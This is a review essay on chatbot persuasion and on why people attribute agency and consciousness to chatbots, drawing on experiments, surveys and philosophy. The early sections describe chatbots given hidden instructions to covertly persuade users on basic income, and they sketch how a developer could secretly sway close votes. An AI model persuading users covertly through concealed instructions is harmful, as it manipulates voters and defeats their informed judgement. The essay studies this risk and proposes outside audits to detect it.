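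For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading a voter with video ads that viewers can't skip. Campaign practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. The video in the experiment also had a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points, but participants had to watch it and were told to pay attention. Twelve experts estimated how much of such an effect would remain on YouTube. Their median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent. This gave an effect of 0.05 percentage points, so persuading one voter would cost $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100.

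The conclusion that chatbots are cheaper depends almost entirely on Chen and colleagues' choice to reduce the effect of the video by 99 percent and not reduce the effect of the chatbot, although they found that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than paid participants were. With the experts' median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The video would match even the cheapest chatbot method on cost if it kept just over 2 percent of its experimental effect in ordinary use. The figures of $48 to $74 are therefore weak evidence that chatbots have made persuasion cheaper for campaigns.

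Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that paid all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. A campaign's chatbot needs people to reply, whereas a newspaper or broadcaster can present an argument to people who never asked for it.

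### Whether familiarity helps

A chatbot that someone has used for months might be more persuasive than one they have just encountered in a survey. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tracked how 992 people's views of a chatbot changed over five consecutive days. They spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking it for advice about their relationships. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had completed, and a third had no personal information.

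With every version of the chatbot, people felt closer to it after each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more inclined to follow its advice. Giving the chatbot personal information did not make people feel closer to it. After the first session, users of the two personalized versions were less inclined to take its advice, perhaps because they found its familiarity presumptuous, but the gap narrowed over the following days. These results fit the small benefit of personalization in political conversations, and suggest that repeated use matters more than what the chatbot knows.

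The increases were small, and the chatbot was giving people advice they had asked for rather than arguing against their views. The experiment on basic income is a better test of whether familiarity helps a persuader. The covert effect was somewhat larger among participants who already trusted the service (0.060 SD, compared with 0.021), but chance could easily explain the difference.

### How much influence is realistic?

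Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. He expects these two obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. The experiment on basic income supports him on both points, but there are several replies to his argument.

Small effects can decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a third of the voters in the resident's city use the same chatbot, and its developer secretly wants the charge to pass. In a close race, about half of those users already agree, leaving a sixth of the electorate to persuade. If the chatbot's covert arguments persuaded 1 percent of them, the developer would gain about 170 votes per 100,000 voters. At the top of the confidence interval, 3.7 percent, it would gain about 620. That could reverse a very close result, but the developer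 would have to start months earlier, without knowing that the result would be close. The estimate also comes from people who were paid to use the chatbot, on an issue chosen because opinions about it were easy to change.

The growth in chatbot use is a more serious objection to Simon's view, because it eases the constraint he considers most important. Anthropic reports that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any previous American election. More passing remarks would probably add little, since people whose conversations had more openings for them were no more persuaded. But requests for help with a ballot measure could matter a great deal if they became more common, because a slanted answer would resemble the overt conversation in length and focus, and the user might have no opinion yet to defend. The experiment on basic income did not test this situation.

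A determined company could also do more than these researchers did. They deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not post-train the models to persuade. A company could post-train its chatbot to persuade, have it argue at greater length, or have it favour certain sources in web searches. It could also use the app's home screen to influence users without changing anything the chatbot says about politics. When Velez and colleagues added a news story and some suggested topics, the share of people who had encountered basic income almost doubled in three weeks. However, users may like more forceful arguments less. When the researchers generated openly persuasive replies to the same messages, a model trained to predict people's preferences rated them 0.41 SD lower than the covert ones. Longer arguments would also be easier to notice, and participants had already noticed persuasion that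 was only one or two sentences long.

Finally, the lack of evidence that any company has shifted an election might only mean that nobody has been in a position to see it. This is plausible for small effects. Velez and colleagues needed a randomized control group and more than 2,500 survey responses to detect theirs, and no opinion poll could attribute a one-point shift to a chatbot. But polls would probably pick up an effect as large as 21 points among millions of users. The difficulty of detecting covert persuasion in ordinary use also doesn't cast doubt on the experiment, which measured its effect without relying on anyone to discover it.

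Covert persuasion leaves traces because the arguments have to appear in the chatbot's replies. Velez and colleagues propose that outside auditors send chatbots the same questions repeatedly and look for answers that become more political. Companies' own monitoring can't replace these audits. Anthropic found that about 0.002 percent of American conversations with Claude included requests that broke its rules on election integrity, but that figure counts misuse by users. A company that had secretly changed its chatbot's instructions would also have little reason to disclose it.

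## Why do people attribute agency to systems that use language?

In the eight-week experiment on basic income, people whose chatbot had hidden instructions were slightly more inclined to say that it was trying to persuade them. Only an agent can try to do something, but most people find it natural to say that a chatbot is trying to do something.

Four accounts of this habit dominate the research. All are older than ChatGPT, and each addresses a different question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explains what people gain by attributing beliefs and goals to a thing. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo explain when people are likely to do it. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon explain how people can treat a computer socially without believing that it has a mind. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner describe which mental capacities people attribute to something when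 they think it has a mind.

### Predicting what a machine will do

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone playing chess against a computer. In principle, the player could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and predict the computer's next move from the laws of physics, by tracing the currents through its circuits. Or she could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions step by step. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. So the player takes the intentional stance. She works out which move would be best, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expects the computer to make it.

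Dennett set out the procedure more fully in *True Believers* (1981). The observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People do this with each other all day without noticing, and the method also works on mice, clams and, to a limited extent, thermostats.

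On this account, people attribute agency when they need a prediction and have no easier way to get one. Attributing agency in this way does not imply that the system has feelings. Dennett says players can treat a chess computer this way whether or not it is conscious. He calls the same treatment of creatures from another planet "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it assumes only that they are rational, perceive things and act, not that they share human pleasures or hopes.

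Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern adds nothing, because everyone already knew it would stay where it is. He is replying to the objection that the method works on anything, since one could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there.

His account would be less convincing as an explanation of ordinary behaviour if people often attributed goals that gave them no useful predictions, and sometimes they do. In a 1944 experiment described by Reinecke, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as fighting, chasing or wanting to escape, although nobody had asked them to predict anything.

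### Knowledge, prediction and company

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) propose three factors to explain why people anthropomorphize at some times and not others. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit. People know much more about people than about language models, so they start from what they know about people. The second is the wish to understand and predict what something will do, and the third is the wish for company. The same chatbot should therefore seem more humanlike to someone who is lonely or puzzled by it than to an engineer who is neither.

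People who want company may be more likely to see a chatbot as humanlike. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. People who said on the first day that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to tended to anthropomorphize the chatbot more. The study didn't randomly assign this desire, so some other trait might explain the link. It also averaged ratings of agency, experience, consciousness and human likeness into one score, so we can't tell whether people who wanted company saw more intention in Replika or more feeling.

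The theory would be wrong if people who wanted company or predictability attributed no more agency than others did, or if learning how a system works made no difference. In practice it is hard to refute, because lonely people may attribute either more agency or less. Guingrich and Graziano note that chronic loneliness can make people distrust others and withdraw, which might reduce their motive to anthropomorphize. A study of loneliness alone therefore can't provide much evidence against the theory. A better test would measure the wish for company directly, as their study did.

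### Social habits without belief

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. In an example that Nass and colleagues give elsewhere, people followed norms of politeness when a computer asked them to evaluate it. Another experiment, which used no artificial intelligence, varied only the style of a computer's pre-written messages. People judged the computer more dominant when the messages sounded confident, and more submissive when they phrased the same information as questions and suggestions.

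This line of research is called "computers are social actors". Its central claim is that a social cue, such as a question in ordinary words, triggers a well-learned routine before the person considers whether it makes sense. Nass and Moon reject anthropomorphism as an explanation of their results. A user can be tactful toward a computer without believing that it has feelings.

Alternatively, users may be directing their politeness at someone they imagine behind the computer. *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) distinguishes responding to the computer itself from responding to an unseen programmer or an imagined person in another room. The congestion-charge chatbot does have a campaign group behind it. The resident would do well to keep that group in mind, but on Nass and Moon's account the habit doesn't require her to think of anyone.

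Habit is probably not the whole explanation, because people's behaviour also seems to depend on who they think wrote the words. In an experiment by Schechtman, participants had a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, and those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room did much more to establish a relationship. The habit may also wear off as a technology becomes familiar. Heyselaar (2023) concludes that the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory no longer applies to desktop computers. It is too early to say whether people will get used to chatbots in the same way, because chatbots are newer and give far more social cues.

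### What people attribute

In 2007, Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people to compare characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and God on a range of mental capacities. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, agency and experience. God scored high on agency and low on experience, while the baby scored high on experience and low on agency. The ability to communicate was grouped with agency, and consciousness with experience.

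This map shows what people attribute but doesn't explain why. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (Waytz and Young, 2014) connected it to the motives in the three-factor theory. Americans imagined working for a government agency that dealt with an enemy country. Some had to predict what the country would do next, while others had to form a friendly relationship with it. In one experiment, 224 people divided $100 million between task forces that would study the country's mental states. The prediction group spent about $66 million on its capacity for purposes and plans, compared with about $60 million in the friendship group. Both groups spent the rest on its emotions and feelings.

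The difference is modest and may not carry over from countries to chatbots, but it suggests that people who use a chatbot to get things done will think more about its agency, while people who use it for company will think more about its experience. The two dimensions also have different moral consequences, since people tend to hold agents responsible and to grant rights to things that can feel. The distinction would be less useful if the two always rose and fell together, and Waytz and Young acknowledge that earlier studies found them highly correlated.

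### What language adds

Until recently, anything that could hold a fluent conversation was a person. When people heard fluent speech, they therefore immediately drew on what they knew about other people, and they were almost always right to do so. According to Reinecke, even infants who cannot yet speak treat communication as a sign of agency, often a stronger one than looking like a typical agent. Reinecke suggests this is because communication only makes sense when there are agents to share knowledge, thoughts and feelings.

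Text alone can be enough to suggest a speaker. Lee and Nass, in *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, describe written language as representing the speech of someone the reader imagines. A chatbot makes a speaker easier to imagine by writing "I", because a sentence like "I think the charge is fair" is hard to understand without supposing that somebody thinks so.

Language also lets people attribute far more specific goals. Dennett writes that it "opens the floodgates of desire attribution", and gives the example of a diner who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could attribute so exact a desire to a creature that couldn't speak. He also calls a person's freely given word the best evidence of what that person wants, and notes that declaring a desire gives someone a reason to stand by it.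 A chatbot can produce equally exact declarations, but nothing necessarily commits it to them in the next conversation.

A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just typed. If a user mentions nurses on night shifts, the next reply is about them. People normally take such a response as proof that the other party has understood, and a chatbot gives them one at every turn. A recorded announcement can also say "I", but it can't respond this way, and few people feel that it is talking to them.

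Reinecke also mentions a theory that people evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking the wind for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. This might explain the first impression a chatbot makes. It is a less convincing explanation for a belief that lasts for months, because a chatbot user, unlike someone who may be facing a predator, has plenty of time to reconsider.

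### One exchange, four accounts

Suppose the resident is alone late one evening and tells the chatbot that the charge would be unfair to nurses who drive to work at night. The chatbot replies that she is right to worry about them, that night workers are exempt, and that it would hate for her to vote no because nobody had told her. She apologizes for not knowing, then asks the chatbot why it cares so much.

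For Dennett, her question makes sense because a goal is the best guide to what the chatbot will do next. If she supposes that it wants a yes vote, she can predict that it will answer any further objection in favour of the charge too. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo would point out that she is alone, that she doesn't know how the program works, and that it sounds like a person. Nass and Moon would focus on her apology and explain it as habit. In Gray, Gray and Wegner's terms, "wants a yes vote" attributes agency to the chatbot, while "would hate" attributes experience to it, if she means it literally.

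These accounts can all be true of the same conversation, but they predict different things if the chatbot's behaviour changes. Suppose it becomes erratic and argues against the charge in every third reply. The intentional stance no longer helps her predict its replies well, so on Dennett's account she has less reason to keep it. The three-factor theory predicts that she will be more inclined to treat the chatbot as an agent, because its puzzling behaviour makes her want to understand it. She might decide that it is having doubts or testing her. Waytz and Young cite several studies in which people who wanted control or predictability saw more mind in other people or in God. These findings favour the three-factor theory as a description of what people do, though Dennett's account better explains when it is useful to treat something as an agent.

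Or suppose someone shows her the chatbot's system prompt. Under the three-factor theory, she should attribute less agency to the chatbot, because what she has learned about the machine now competes with what she knows about people. Dennett would expect only a partial change. She can tell from the prompt which side the chatbot will take, but to predict how it will answer a new objection, she still has to ask what a clever advocate would say. Nass and Moon would expect her to keep apologizing to it, because the wording that triggers the habit hasn't changed, but to deny, if asked, that a chatbot can take offence. So a researcher who read only the transcript would overestimate her belief that the chatbot has a mind, while a questionnaire alone wouldn't reveal the habit.

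Finally, suppose she discovers that the exemption doesn't exist. If she attributes agency but not experience to the chatbot, she may blame it for lying and insult it without feeling guilty. Waytz and Young's experiments only partly support this division between blame and moral concern. In one experiment about China, people with a friendly aim thought the country deserved more moral concern, but people who had to predict its actions did not clearly hold it more responsible.

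### Whether attributing agency is a mistake

People who call the attribution of agency an illusion can point to how language models work. Because a model learned to predict text written largely by people with opinions, it would produce "I think" whether or not it thought anything. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) describes how a model asked how it wrote a text may falsely claim to have read a passage aloud to check its flow. A model will also argue just as warmly for either side of a campaign, depending on its instructions, and we would not say that a person who did the same for each employer had convictions.

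Comșa, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compares the feeling of talking to a conscious being to a persistent cognitive illusion, which people can go on experiencing after they have rejected it. The feeling that a chatbot has intentions may persist in the same way. In Scientific American's *AI isn't conscious—but we may be bringing it to life*, Simon Duan suggests that users extend part of their own consciousness into a chatbot, as a player does with a character in a video game. This comparison recognizes what the user contributes, but a player controls the character, whereas the campaign's chatbot argues against the resident and brings up facts she has never heard.

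Dennett would deny that attributing agency to these systems is an illusion, at least for beliefs and goals. He holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he adds that this is so "whatever its innards". On this view, even an accurate account of how a chatbot predicts the next word can't by itself show that it has no goals.

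Dennett argues that goals are real patterns in behavior, not just an observer's interpretation. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that the broker was ordering 500 shares of General Motors, because he could have placed the same order with countless other movements. The campaign's chatbot can likewise defend the charge in countless different words, and an observer who noticed only the words would miss the pattern that connects them.

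The evidence on how far the pattern extends is mixed. In the persuasion game run by Moore and colleagues, a rational persuader trying to win would have asked what the listener knew and wanted, but the model o3 seldom did. Someone who predicted its play from the intentional stance would have been wrong. The opposing campaign used the same model, which also suggests that the goal belongs to the model together with its instructions, not to the model alone.

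Dennett's thermostat example shows why such limits matter. A simple thermostat hardly has beliefs about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. If engineers give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it becomes less and less interchangeable, until it makes sense to say that it has beliefs about this particular room. A chatbot that only produces text is somewhere in between. It can discuss the city's buses at length, but it can't see one or notice that the timetable has changed. The case for attributing goals is stronger for a system that can look things up and act over several days.

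### The chatbot as a character

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should think of a chatbot as playing a role. As Comșa summarizes it, a model trained to imitate human speech can produce apparently personal reports by playing a conscious human, without having any experience itself. Role-playing would explain the claim about reading aloud, since human writers do that. It would also explain why a chatbot may give a different reason for its "opinion" each time it regenerates its answer, as several actors might improvise the same part differently.

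The proposal lets people use ordinary language without taking it too literally. The resident can say that the character wants a yes vote, as a theatregoer says that Iago wants to ruin Othello, and use that description to predict its lines. But she shouldn't conclude that the character is harmless, because it can still win a real vote, just as a person who plays a con artist on the telephone and collects real money has committed fraud.

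The comparison between a chatbot and an actor is imperfect because an actor has opinions of his own that he puts aside while performing, and it is unclear whether there is anything comparable behind a chatbot's character. Taken too literally, the metaphor suggests that a hidden agent is playing the character, which is the idea it was supposed to remove. Developers also post-train their models to keep much the same character across millions of conversations. The more stable that character becomes, the less difference it makes to a user whether the model has the character's goals or only plays someone who has them.

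### Attributing consciousness

Dennett's argument about goals does not settle whether a chatbot feels anything, because people can predict what it will do without knowing whether it has feelings. The role-play account does not settle this either. It shows that a chatbot's claim to have feelings is poor evidence that it has any, but a denial is no better evidence that it has none. Comșa quotes a Gemini model's first-person denial from March 2026, "I don't have a 'self' behind the screen". Developers' post-training probably shaped that answer.

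Comșa thinks it is currently impossible to say whether AI can be conscious, and recommends agnosticism. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness even for humans, and depending on the theory, they place its beginning anywhere from a few weeks after conception to after birth. Some theorists think the right computations would be enough to make a machine conscious, while others think consciousness depends on processes found only in living things. Most experts doubt that current systems are conscious but are less sure about future ones.

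Whether users are being reasonable is easier to answer. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) identifies ten attitudes that a person who says "the chatbot is conscious" might hold, ordered roughly from least to most committed.

| Attitude | Example | Peters's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | A company hints at it to attract users | Misleads others |
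| Conformist affirmation | A survey respondent gives the answer that seems expected | Benign |
| Allegiance affirmation | A member of a fan forum shows loyalty | Misleads others |
| Imaginative affirmation | A user plays along because it is more fun | Benign |
| Acceptance | Someone acts as if it were true, as a precaution | Benign |
| In-between belief | Someone sincerely says so, but their automatic reactions don't fit | Borderline |
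| Unbiased belief | A first-time user infers it from the conversation and would revise it | Benign |
| Biased belief | A user explains away strong evidence because the belief is comforting | Irrational |
| Non-bizarre delusion | A user's unshakeable belief that the chatbot loves him ruins his marriage | Irrational |
| Bizarre delusion | A user is convinced that the chatbot is a god | Irrational |

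Replika's owners illustrate strategic pretence. They advertise Replika as an "empathetic friend" that cares, while stating on a help page that it is not a sentient being.

Some irrational beliefs may be excusable. Peters borrows two conditions from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti: the belief must help the person learn or think in some important way, and the person must have no more rational belief available that would do the same. A newcomer who can't imagine how a machine could talk so well might meet both conditions, even after an expert has corrected her. An isolated or bereaved person whose main listener has become a chatbot might also meet them, although Peters warns that the harm of a delusion may far outweigh this benefit. Users who could easily accept the truth but find it less entertaining don't meet the conditions, and neither do developers who believe their product is conscious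 because that belief is good for business. Peters also holds companies partly responsible, because the more humanlike they make a chatbot, the harder it is for users to reach a more accurate belief.

Weizenbaum's phrase "delusional thinking" seems even less apt under the psychiatric definition Peters uses. By that definition, a delusion withstands overwhelming evidence, impairs the person's life and is not typically shared by others in the same culture. As more people come to think that chatbots may be conscious, that belief alone becomes harder to count as a delusion.

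Peters focuses on consciousness but thinks that much of the analysis applies to other human traits. Applying it to agency takes some care. Peters mentions a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot. The man had offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot would save the planet. Peters argues that he must have believed, at least implicitly, that the chatbot was conscious, because he thought it could understand his offer and keep a promise. But understanding an offer and keeping a promise are matters of agency, and someone could trust a machine to do both without believing that it felt anything.

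Lemoine's case concerns consciousness and is hard to place in the table. He is a software engineer, so he may belong with the technically trained users whom Peters blames. But Peters also allows that a well-informed person may reasonably require less evidence than others do, perhaps because they think overlooking a conscious being is worse than wrongly crediting a machine with consciousness. The resulting belief is unbiased if the person applies the same standard to similar cases and would give up the belief given contrary evidence. We can't tell from Lemoine's conviction alone whether he would have done either.

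## How common is the attribution, and what strengthens or weakens it?

Depending on the survey, a third to three quarters of people see some consciousness in chatbots. Much of this variation comes from how researchers ask. They can't observe an attribution directly, so they infer it from ratings, people's own words or behaviour, and these measures often give different results.

### Ratings and open questions

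In mid-2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans to rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100. Sixty-seven percent chose a number above 1. The headline of the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) summarized the result as "Most people say yes".

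Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans the same question in the summer of 2024. This time 57 percent chose a number above 1, but the median answer was 6 out of 100 and the mean was 21.5. An answer as low as 2 is hardly a yes, and many of these people may have been leaving room for doubt, which is reasonable because experts can't settle the question either.

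Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found higher ratings. In 2024, the study's 1,100 participants, in ten countries, chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and it had been instructed not to claim human characteristics. On five-point scales, 75 percent then gave it one of the two highest ratings for "conscious", 78 percent for "empathetic" and 90 percent for "intelligent".

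The researchers also asked participants to describe in their own words what made them feel they were, or were not, talking to a human. Fewer than 0.5 percent (at most five people) mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent).

| Study | Question | Result |
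|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | Capacity for conscious experience, 1 to 100 | 67% above 1 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | The same | 57% above 1; median 6 |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | How conscious the chatbot was, 1 to 5 | 75% chose 4 or 5 |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | What made it seem human or not, in their own words | Under 0.5% mentioned consciousness |

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that rating scales prompt people to endorse traits they would not have thought of on their own. That is plausible, but the open question was about what people had noticed, and nobody can see consciousness. If the resident had to explain how she knows her neighbour is conscious, she would probably mention that he answers when she speaks to him. Similarly, a participant who sincerely thought the chatbot was conscious could have written only about the flow of the conversation.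 The percentages for the open question are also rough, because two researchers who sorted the same answers into themes agreed only weakly (0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

The survey results may also differ partly because people understood "conscious" differently. The Americans rated whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, whereas people who have just had a lively chat may call their partner "conscious" because it seemed alert. Participants in the ten countries answered in nine languages, and the translations of the word may not all mean quite the same thing.

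### Cleverness, intentions and feelings

Questions about specific abilities get more consistent answers. In the 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues, Americans gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, but only 12 for ten capacities related to experience, such as happiness and fear. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 Americans to rate language models on 40 capacities, using a seven-point scale. The capacities they classed as cognitive averaged 4.6, and the emotional ones 1.8.

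The two studies classify agency differently. In the survey by Colombatto and colleagues, planning and deciding were among the capacities related to intelligence, so people seem fairly willing to attribute them. But when Chen and colleagues grouped capacities by how similarly people rated them, intentions, beliefs and free will were in the same group as the emotions. Together with having thoughts and being self-aware, these averaged about 2.1 out of 7, while reasoning, knowing, remembering, computing and intelligence averaged 5.6.

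Most of these people thought that a language model could reason, but not that it intended anything. The resident might say that the chatbot "decided" to mention the buses and still deny that it has intentions. Researchers would conclude that she attributes agency to it if they asked only about deciding, but not if they asked only about intentions. The ratings are also a problem for the two-part map of agency and experience, because they separate cleverness from everything else more clearly than they separate agency from experience.

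### What behaviour adds

Peters points out that studies of consciousness attribution have relied on what people report. A user might sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious but feel guilty after insulting it, and a questionnaire would record only the denial.

Behaviour can be ambiguous too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked with a chatbot for four weeks, then chose whether to say goodbye to it, which took extra time. Forty-four percent said goodbye. People in a separate group who had talked with it only once had about half the odds of doing so, which suggests some attachment. But people who had used the coldest version of the chatbot also said goodbye at a high rate, so some were probably just being polite, as Nass and Moon would expect.

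In the 2024 American survey, people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general, but they were no more likely to follow it on a quiz.

Even a long questionnaire can measure something other than belief in a mind. In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, the control group rated word games such as Wordle on the same anthropomorphism scale that the other group used for Replika. The control group attributed some mental states to the games, perhaps because they thought of a game as an opponent. It is unlikely that many of them believed a word game was conscious, so a score above the minimum may reflect a playful way of speaking.

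### Changing how the chatbot behaves

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of a chatbot to find out what causes people to see it as humanlike. Some versions had a human name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and replies that varied in length and speed. Others had a robot emoji and gave fast, neutral replies. Separately, the researchers varied whether the chatbot was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions or stuck to the facts.

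People rated the chatbot with both sets of humanlike features 0.39 points more humanlike on the five-point scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.52) than the one with neither. Each set alone added about 0.2 points. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not clearly change. This fits the "computers are social actors" account fairly well, because social cues led people to treat the chatbot more like a person and send it more messages without detectably changing how conscious they thought it was.

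The paper's abstract describes the increase in anthropomorphism as reliable across all the countries. However, the combined features clearly raised the humanlike rating only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Egypt, India or Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People in Egypt and India had also given high ratings in the first study, which left less room for an increase.

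The humanlike features did not generally increase trust. To measure trust by behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The software tripled whatever they sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the data rule out an average difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. But participants had been told that the chatbot wanted to maximize its own points, which gave them a good reason to ignore how humanlike it seemed.

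Brazilian participants said they trusted the more humanlike chatbot more, while Japanese participants said they trusted the chatbot less when it had a name and informal style but was not also warm. Both results are tentative because the researchers estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 estimates would look significant by chance even if the features had no effect.

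*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why human likeness and trust do not always go together. Each of its 115 participants, most of them around 20 years old, had 18 interactions with a chatbot, for a total of more than 2,000. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for half the participants, and two kinds of empathy for the rest: cognitive empathy (recognizing what the user feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Each quality had three levels.

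| Change from lowest to highest level | Human likeness (points on a seven-point scale) | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.3 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | No clear effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.5 |

Warmth had the largest effect on how humanlike people found a chatbot, while competence mattered most for trust. The humanlike features that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested did not change the chatbot's perceived competence, so it is unsurprising that they did not change trust either. The middle level of warmth increased human likeness about as much as the highest, so most of the gain came from replacing a deliberately cold chatbot with an ordinarily friendly one. A campaign would therefore gain little from making its chatbot effusive.

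These results fit the first part of the three-factor theory, because a warm reply brings people to mind more readily than a correct one. They don't count against Dennett's account, because Kadambi and colleagues asked only about human likeness. When a chess program improves, its opponent has more reason to predict its moves by treating it as if it had goals, but the program doesn't become any more human.

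Their abstract also reports that personal topics, such as relationship advice, strengthened the effects. The evidence for this is weak, because topic explained little of the variation in ratings and no difference between any two topics remained clear after correction for multiple comparisons.

### A month of conversations

Four minutes may be too short to change anyone's mind about consciousness. Kirk and colleagues ran a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions. The most distant version was cold and formal, while the most relationship-seeking one joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have life experiences and took a personal interest in the user.

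On 100-point scales, people who used the relationship-seeking versions rated their chatbot 14.5 points more like a friend and less like a tool than people who used the distant ones did. They also agreed more that AI *seems* conscious (by 11.0 points) and that it *is* conscious and can feel (by 4.9 points). The second difference was smaller, so many people evidently had a stronger impression that AI is conscious without believing it, much like the persistent illusion Comșa describes. Most participants still believed at the end that AI is not conscious.

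In a parallel experiment, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later on whether people believed that AI is conscious. This may be why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no effect on consciousness ratings. Other possible reasons are that their chatbots differed less from each other and could not claim to have feelings.

Memory and subject matter, which the researchers assigned at random, had smaller effects. People rated AI 4.5 points more conscious if their chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and 5.4 points more conscious if they discussed emotional and personal matters rather than British politics. The congestion-charge chatbot will mostly discuss policy with first-time users, so it is likely to benefit little from either effect.

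People found the moderately relationship-seeking version most like a friend, and the most extreme one put them off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the level that had the largest effect. People found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging as the weeks passed, but they continued to see them as more like a friend.

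Particular phrases may also matter. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which a model's comments on its own thinking and expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. The same cue made the model seem less conscious to some respondents, so an average effect can hide opposite reactions.

### Changing what people are told

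People also form their ideas of language models from advertisements, news and films. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch either no video or one of three, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions that have intentions. These correspond to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances, respectively.

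The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point on the seven-point scale, compared with the other groups. The increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers weren't simply repeating what they had heard. Nine months later, a second experiment with 604 people had the same result.

The machine video did not lower the ratings below those of people who had watched nothing. This fits poorly with the three-factor theory, under which learning how a system works should make people rely less on what they know about humans. The emotional ratings were too low to fall much, but the cognitive ratings could have fallen a lot. A few minutes of explanation may not be enough, and the case of Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA for months, suggests that even long familiarity with a program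 may not stop people from treating it as humanlike.

Watching a model make mistakes had more effect, at least on some people. In the second experiment, participants answered eight factual questions with the help of a model's replies, six of which were wrong, self-contradictory or both. Among people who had seen the companion or tool video, those who rated language models after this task rated their cognitive capacities 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than those who rated them before it. The other two groups showed no clear drop. Ratings of the set of capacities that included intentions didn't change, although the three-factor theory predicts that puzzling behaviour will lead people to see more agency. Perhaps participants saw the contradictions as simple errors that needed no further explanation.

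The machine video made people more careful when a reply contradicted itself. They gave the same answer as the model 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent across all groups. Otherwise, the videos made no clear difference to how often people followed the model.

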